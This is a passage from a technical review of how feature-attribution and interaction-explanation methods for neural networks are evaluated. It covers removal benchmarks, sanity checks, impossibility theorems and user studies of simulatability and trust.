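Removal tests don't need annotations. *H-Sets* (2026) contains the most recent comparison of interaction methods on image classifiers, covering four networks and two datasets, ImageNet and CUB (a collection of bird photographs).

H-Sets uses a segmentation program to divide the image into regions. In a region, it starts from the pixel with the highest integrated gradients score and adds pixels whose second derivatives with that pixel exceed a threshold. It repeats this from the pixels it has added, until the group reaches a maximum of 2,000 pixels for ImageNet or 3,000 for CUB. Finally, it scores five groups by integrating gradients in the direction of each group and of random subsets of that group.

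The paper uses a test called ROAD, which removes the highest-scoring pixels in steps and fills the gaps with noisy linear estimates. This is meant to keep the images closer to the training data than blacking out pixels would, without requiring retraining. The results are averages over 1,000 correctly classified images, and a higher number means the network's output fell further. MoXI, another recent interaction method, reveals image patches one at a time.

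| Dataset and network | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| CUB, VGG | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| CUB, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
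| CUB, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| CUB, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

H-Sets leads in the paper's main comparison, which leaves out DeepLIFT. In the appendix, DeepLIFT beats H-Sets on two of the four ImageNet networks despite giving each pixel a single score. On the bird photographs, integrated gradients beats Archipelago on every network.

H-Sets' lead may not come from interactions. When the search started from random pixels instead of those chosen by integrated gradients, the CUB scores fell to 0.50, 0.49, 0.52 and 0.57, below plain integrated gradients on three of the four networks. So much of the method's success on these images seems to depend on per-pixel scores. ROAD also removes pixels in order of their scores, so a good ranking of pixels can do well on it even if the groups are wrong.

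The paper describes its scoring formula as combining directional gradients with Harsanyi dividends. Calculating a dividend means subtracting the values of some subsets, but the published formula only adds them. It also takes absolute values, so evidence for the class and evidence against it both count as positive. The paper claims that the scores are linear, which requires a network and its negative to get opposite scores. For a fixed group of pixels, they would get the same scores.

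A second test in the paper replaced random sets of pixels with baseline values and correlated the change in the output with the scores of those pixels. The paper says that H-Sets consistently did best, but in its results Archipelago did better on the ImageNet DenseNet (0.059 against 0.034) and two other methods did better on the CUB DenseNet. Most of the correlations, including all of those for integrated gradients, were close to zero, and differences between those are weak evidence for any method.

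H-Sets took between 16 and 46 seconds per image, compared with less than 0.3 seconds for integrated gradients. In one informal test with a known answer, a digit classifier was trained on images with a small patch that gave away the label, and H-Sets highlighted the patch.

### Is it fair to add up scores for single features?

Papers on groups and interactions often use integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, CD or agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) as comparison methods. They use them in different ways:

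| Method tested | Comparison methods | How the paper used them |
|---|---|---|
| CD (Murdoch and colleagues) | Integrated gradients | Added word scores over each phrase |
| SOC and SCD (Jin and colleagues) | CD, ACD | Compared word and phrase scores with linear coefficients and human ratings |
| HEDGE (Chen and colleagues) | CD, ACD | Deleted words ranked by CD; scattered the words of phrases chosen by ACD |
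| HE (Ju and colleagues) | ACD | Removed groups of words taken from its trees |
| Integrated Hessians (Janizek and colleagues) | CD | Compared pair scores with simulated interactions |
| Archipelago (Tsang and colleagues) | Integrated gradients | Added scores over phrases and image segments |
| H-Sets (*H-Sets*) | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Removed pixels in order of their scores |

Adding up the scores of a group of features can be a fair way to measure their joint effect, because the sum includes interactions inside the group. For x₁x₂ at (1,1), integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2, and the total is the full joint effect of 1. If a group doesn't interact with the other features, completeness and linearity guarantee that its integrated gradients scores add up to its joint effect. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that such sums satisfy their Set Attribution axiom.

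The sum is wrong when the group interacts with features outside it. In the AND unit, {a} gets 1/2 from integrated gradients when b is also on, but the joint effect of {a} is 0. In the first comparison in the table, integrated gradients scored only 0.33 at separating positive phrases from negative ones. Likely causes are interactions with the rest of the review, the baseline of full stops, and noise in the gradients. Ignoring interactions within the phrases cannot be the reason.

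Summed scores are an unfair comparison if the aim is to measure the surplus, because the sum for two features minus their individual scores is always zero. Both the sum and ArchAttribute give the pair a score of 1 for the AND unit and for the OR unit, so outperforming summed scores doesn't show that ArchAttribute can distinguish a unit that needs both features from one that needs only either.

A better comparison for a surplus method would run the same attribution method twice, once with the second feature on and once with it off, as DFIM does for DNA. Janizek and colleagues left DFIM out of their experiments because they considered it unsuitable for continuous features, but we could still switch a continuous feature between its baseline and actual values.

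CD is also at a disadvantage in comparisons because researchers testing their own method often have to choose CD's rules for new kinds of layer, and a poor result for CD can reflect that choice. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind attributions. Reporting such details would also make these comparisons easier to judge.

### Networks with random weights

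In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that don't require removing input features or annotating data. One test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, and the other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels. Both produce a network that computes something different from the original, so its explanations should also differ.

Integrated Hessians passed both tests on a small simulated dataset. Janizek and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0 between the original interaction scores and those from either altered network. DeepLIFT passed a similar test run by Sixt and colleagues.

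The results for integrated gradients depend on how the test compares two explanations. In 2018, Sundararajan and Taly replied to Adebayo and colleagues that ignoring the signs of the scores, and including pixels that match the baseline, can make attributions seem insensitive to the weights. With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, so two attributions for a handwritten digit on a black background agree on most pixels even if they come from unrelated networks.

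Similar explanations of different networks are not always a mistake. If new weights turned the AND unit into the OR unit, integrated gradients and Shapley values would still give each input 1/2. This would count as a failure on the test, although both sets of scores are correct by their own definitions. It is better described as a loss of information, which fits Sarpong and Commey's view that failures on these tests follow from a method's assumptions. Passing doesn't prove accuracy either, because a method that used the weights to generate meaningless numbers would easily pass.

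### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that someone who sees only the attributions from a complete and linear method, such as integrated gradients or SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at how the model behaves near the input. Questions about this behavior include whether a higher income would help a rejected loan applicant and whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

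We can see how the proof works with two models that depend on a single feature. The input is 5, the baseline is 0, and both models are linear between the points below.

| Value of the feature | 0 (baseline) | 4 | 5 (input) | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Raising the feature from 5 to 6 increases the output of model A and decreases that of model B. But completeness requires the feature's score to be f(5) − f(0), which is 1 for both models. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether raising the feature would increase or decrease the output.

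The general proof does the same for any two kinds of behaviour near the input. The behaviour fixes the output at the input but not at a baseline farther away, so we can give the attribution any value by changing the output at the baseline. If model A's output at the baseline were −10, for instance, its score would be 10, although it would behave as before between 4 and 6. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features, because it guarantees that when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the same score as it would alone.

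Suppose the user follows any rule for guessing from the score, and under that rule answers "B" with probability p when the score is 1. The user is then right about model B with probability p and about model A with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user guessed without the score.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the range the question is about. Second, the possible models must include simple functions with a few bends, such as models A and B, which ReLU networks can represent easily.

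Scoring interactions does not avoid the problem. With one feature, the Integrated Hessians matrix has a single cell, which must also equal 1 for both models. ArchAttribute and DeepLIFT give 1 too. The theorem doesn't cover CD, because CD isn't complete, but this doesn't show that CD would do better.

Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example of the mistake, a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on the trial's result. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it needs features with more than a few possible values and a rule is either in force or not, but the inference is still unsafe. For exclusive or at (1,1), both Shapley values are zero, but switching either input off changes the output from 0 to 1.

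### Does this happen with trained networks?

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce pairs like models A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is more common than the worst case alone would suggest. The first is a proof for functions of the form axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a bell curve. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the function's slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

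The other is a set of experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each dataset. The experiments changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the change in the output. They tested whether the sign and size of a feature's attribution predicted the direction of that change, and whether its size predicted which features the output was most sensitive to.

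SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. On tabular data, simpler local methods such as the gradient and LIME sometimes did much better. For integrated gradients, using each feature's minimum value as the baseline generally worked better than using averages, but there was no way to know this in advance.

The image results are less informative because each feature was a single pixel, and few people want to know what happens when one pixel changes slightly. The gradient, which should predict small changes well, was also close to chance. The results on tabular data are more worrying because they concern questions that a loan applicant might ask.

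### Questions that escape the theorem

Attributions describe a model's behaviour correctly if the model is linear. The gradient is reliable for a small enough change in a feature, but complete and linear methods can still fail for such small changes because they also depend on the distant baseline.

The theorem also doesn't apply to questions about moving a feature all the way to its baseline. With a single feature, the attribution is exactly the resulting change in output. With several features, interactions can still make the attributions misleading. For example, the inputs to the AND and OR units get equal scores, but removing one input has a different effect in each unit.

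The most general solution is to skip the attributions and run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for finding out whether a model depends on a feature, as long as its slope has a known limit L. If the feature can move by δ and we want to detect changes in output of at least ε, then n random tries detect a real dependence with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

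and never raise a false alarm. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries give a probability of 92%. The cost rises exponentially when several features can move together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that over 90% would take roughly 20,000 runs.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, that scores for single features fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features. The paper says that Bilodeau and colleagues, by contrast, need complex models for their result and offer no clear way forward. This overstates the difference, because their counterexamples need only a few bends and they prove that running the model repeatedly can work.

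*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines rankings of strongly correlated features. If a model ranks one of two interchangeable features higher, another model with the same loss can swap their roles and give the opposite ranking. In simulations where the two features had equal effects, SHAP rankings flipped about half the time, however strong the correlation. Conditional SHAP, which accounts for correlations between features, did not solve the problem. The scores may still be right for each model, because two equally accurate models may really rely on different features. But a ranking from one trained model is weak evidence about which feature matters in the world.

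## Whether the explanations help people

An explanation can match what a model computes and still be useless to the person reading it. Researchers began testing hierarchical explanations on people in 2018, but most of the studies are small, and many measure which explanation people prefer rather than whether it helps them.

### Choosing the better of two networks

Singh and colleagues tested ACD, which scores nested groups of words or pixels, on eleven graduate students at their own university who had all taken a machine learning class. In each question, a student saw explanations from two networks and had to decide which network was more accurate overall. One was a trained network, and the other was a copy with some of its weights randomly shuffled.

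Each question used two inputs. One network classified the first input correctly and the other classified the second correctly, so students couldn't pick the network with more right answers. Each question showed explanations from ACD, CD, integrated gradients or occlusion. Every student answered three questions for each method on each of three datasets, for a total of 36 comparisons.

| Dataset | Weights shuffled | Accuracy before and after | Result |
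|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 25% | 85.8%, 79.8% | ACD significantly better than integrated gradients and occlusion, but not CD |
| MNIST (digits) | 25% | 97.7%, 79.6% | Little difference between methods |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.8% | 42.8%, 32.3% | Only ACD beat chance, with p-values of 0.07 to 0.15 against the others |

These results are based on 33 answers per method and dataset, so students who were only guessing could easily have scored from about 33% to 67%. Each set of 33 answers also covers just three pairs of inputs, so the results might not hold for other inputs.

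The comparison with CD matters most for judging hierarchical explanations, because ACD shows the CD scores for single features and adds groups of features. Any advantage over CD should therefore come from the groups, but this advantage was not significant on any dataset. On film reviews, CD alone also beat chance. Singh and colleagues repeat in their 2021 chapter that ACD did substantially better than the non-hierarchical methods on ImageNet, but they leave out the p-values.

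Shuffled weights are also an unusual kind of fault. The survey told students that blue meant positive sentiment, as in "great", and red meant negative, as in "terrible", so a student could do well by choosing the network whose colours made more sense. This is a reasonable way to spot a damaged network, but it may not work on one that has learned a plausible shortcut, such as using skates to recognise a hockey puck, because the explanation can still look sensible.

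### Why trust is a poor measure

In the second part of the survey, the students saw four explanations of the same prediction and ranked them by how much each made them trust the model. ACD's average rank on ImageNet was 3.5, where 4 is the best. It ranked significantly higher than every other method on ImageNet and SST (p < 0.005), but on MNIST it ranked significantly higher than only occlusion.

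Singh and colleagues tested trust using only the accurate networks and only correct predictions, so more trust was always appropriate. A method that made every network look sensible would have scored very well. Testing whether ACD lowered trust in the weakened networks, which they already had, would have been much more informative. On ImageNet, the evidence that ACD increased trust is stronger than the evidence that it helped students identify the better network.

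The students could also recognise ACD by its extra rows showing groups. Some may have known it was the new method from their own university, or preferred the more detailed display.

Jin and colleagues used the same trust ranking for SOC and SCD, which average a phrase's score over sampled contexts, but did not ask subjects to choose the better model. On SST, subjects ranked explanations of a BERT model from SOC, SCD, ACD and GradSHAP. SOC ranked significantly above ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). For an LSTM trained on TACRED, subjects ranked explanations from SOC, SCD, CD and a method that scores a phrase by feeding it to the model alone. SCD ranked highest, significantly above CD and the phrase-alone method (p < 10⁻⁶). The paper does not report the number of subjects.

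This study was fairer in that all four methods used the same grammatical tree on SST, so a more elaborate display can't explain the ranking. But SOC's averaged scores are probably close to what a reader expects a phrase to mean, so people may trust them even when the model used the phrase in an unusual way.

Other studies measured which explanations people preferred. *Can I trust you more?* had 60 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compare LIME explanations with versions that also grouped some interacting words. Five workers judged each of 40 sentences, and the majority preferred the version with an interaction for 26 of them (65%). The reported p-value of 0.029 matches an approximate one-sided test. An exact two-sided test gives about 0.08.

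In *ShapBPT* (2026), 20 participants each viewed four photographs and, for each one, ranked four heat maps by how helpful they were for understanding a prediction. Two of the maps came from methods that estimate Shapley values by splitting the image into a hierarchy of smaller and smaller regions. ShapBPT splits it according to its colours and shapes, and participants ranked its map first 51% of the time. The other method splits the image into rectangles, and its map was ranked first only 6% of the time, less often than the map from either method without a hierarchy. Evidently, using a hierarchy wasn't enough to make participants prefer a map. They may have liked ShapBPT because its regions follow the outline of the object, but the regions would do that even if the network had based its prediction on something else.

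### Predicting what the model will do

A better test is to have people predict the model's output, because their answers can be checked. If an explanation helps someone understand the model, their predictions should become more accurate. Researchers call this simulatability.

Chen and colleagues asked nine Mechanical Turk workers to guess a model's predictions on 100 IMDB film reviews. The workers saw each review along with the word or phrase that a method had scored highest, limited to five words. They could also answer that they couldn't tell. For an LSTM, the guesses matched the prediction this often:

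| Explanation | Matching guesses |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 89% |
| LIME | 85% |
| Leave one out | 82% |
| Sampled Shapley values | 78% |
| ACD | 68% |
| KernelSHAP | 56% |

HEDGE's lead over LIME, which scores single words, is small. The study had no group of workers without explanations. The LSTM was 87% accurate, so someone who ignored the explanations and judged every review correctly would have matched 87% of its predictions. For BERT, the same strategy would have matched 97%, but workers using HEDGE's explanations matched only 75%. Chen and colleagues suggest that more accurate models may be harder to interpret. A simpler reading is that a few words from a review often reveal less about the prediction than the whole review does.

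The workers saw only the top phrase from each ACD tree, so ACD's low score in this study doesn't show that trees are unhelpful either.

The largest study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), avoids several of these problems, although it covers only methods that score single features. The researchers recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and kept 723 after excluding those who weren't cooperating. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, so nothing learned from one method could affect the results for another. In the ACD study, by contrast, the students saw the same inputs with all four methods.

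In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and the explanations, then predicted the network's output on seven new images. The new images had no explanations, so an explanation could not reveal the answer. One control group saw heat maps of the parts of an image that naturally attract attention. These maps did not depend on the network.

Participants predicted a network's output in three tasks. In the first, the network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, a flaw planted for participants to find. In the second, a network distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. In the third, an ImageNet network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the first and third tasks, half of the network's predictions were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help. The table shows how often participants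 were correct in the last round.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated heat map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Gradient times input | 67.9% | 79.5% | 62.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

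SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM makes a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network. Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the planted flaw. Integrated gradients did not, although by the end people shown it scored about ten points higher than people shown no explanation. With about 30 people per group, the study could easily miss a moderate effect. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes.

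Colin and colleagues also found that a standard pixel-removal test did not predict which methods help people. On the first two tasks, some of the least useful methods were among the best on the removal test. This is a serious problem for researchers who choose between methods by such tests alone.

They suggest that attributions failed on the foxes because a heat map shows which regions the network used but not what it detected there. Knowing that the ears mattered doesn't help if both species have similar ears. In support of this, they found that attributions were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But they compared only three tasks, which may also have differed in other ways. If they are right, grouping the ears with the snout wouldn't be enough, because a reader still wouldn't know which shape the network responded to.

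### Explanations that made no difference, or did harm

Several other studies found little or no benefit from explaining individual predictions. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people estimated ages from photographs. Seeing the model's prediction improved their estimates by 1.8 years on average. Seeing only an explanation for each photograph had a small effect that wasn't significant, while a general guide to the model improved estimates by 1.2 years.

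*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) revisits an earlier study in which real users reviewed transactions for fraud. None of the explanation methods did better than showing no explanation. The researchers then replaced the users with an algorithm to test whether the explanations contained information useful for detecting fraud. The algorithm's performance did not differ significantly with and without explanations, so the earlier result was probably not due to how the users handled them.

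Explanations can also make people worse at predicting a model's behaviour. In *MaNtLE* (2023), 23 workers predicted the behaviour of classifiers before and after seeing explanations. LIME's scores for single features improved their predictions in 15% of cases and worsened them in 38%. MaNtLE's explanations, written in ordinary sentences, improved predictions in 46% of cases and worsened them in 19%. The study was small and tested the researchers' own method, but it suggests the form of an explanation can matter as much as its content.

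Some evidence suggests that explanations at several levels of detail help people. In *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020), 30 data scientists from three companies predicted the output of a loan approval model, and did substantially better with the paper's method than with two alternatives. However, the method's hierarchy consists of groups of similar applicants, not groups of features, so we can't infer from this result whether ACD or HEDGE would help.

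Some researchers now use models in place of human subjects because human studies are slow and expensive. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) trains one model to predict another's outputs and measures how much its accuracy improves when it also receives the highest-scoring features. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can predict the outputs without using the explanations. People can do this too, and Chen and colleagues' workers could have done so by reading the review. Both kinds of study therefore need a comparison group that gets no explanation.

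### Do people read interaction scores correctly?

Archipelago's inventors expected readers to take a positive surplus for "bad, awful" as praise, but none of these studies tested whether they do. *Can I trust you more?* added the interaction to the scores of the separate words, so the workers saw one combined score for the group, which is closer to a joint effect than to a surplus.

The nearest evidence comes from charts of tabular data. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool that shows how a prediction changes as the user adds features. One view separates a new feature's main effect from its interaction with the earlier features. In data on bicycle rentals, for example, winter lowers rentals overall, and its interaction with the time of day lowers them further in the morning but raises them slightly in the evening. All five machine learning experts who tried the tool struggled with this view. Three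 eventually felt they understood it, but the researchers didn't check whether they did. The experts still rated the charts as helpful for interpreting interactions, which is another reason to be careful with ratings.

People without a technical background seem to find interactions at least as hard. In *EUCA* (2021), only a few participants correctly read a heat map of how two features, such as age and body weight, jointly affect a prediction. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that interactions among several features are often hard to visualise and understand, and call for more user studies.

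Even a score for a single word can mislead people if it is surprising. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) studies words that predict the opposite sentiment from the one people expect. For example, "problems" might predict a positive review because people write "no problems", but a score for the word alone doesn't show this. Without help, participants judged the direction of such words correctly only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. After seeing examples of a word in context, they were better at naming situations in which the model's use of it made sense. This supports showing phrases, although participants saw example sentences rather than interaction scores.

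Researchers could easily test how people read a surplus by asking them to predict the effect of deleting a word. In the earlier example, the output is −2 for "bad" or "awful" alone and −3 for both, so deleting "awful" from the pair raises the output by 1. One group could see only the surplus of +1, which they might take for praise and so expect the output to fall. A second group could see only the joint effect of −3, and would expect a rise but couldn't tell how large. A third could see the two separate effects and the surplus, which are enough to work out the answer. A fourth could see only the text.
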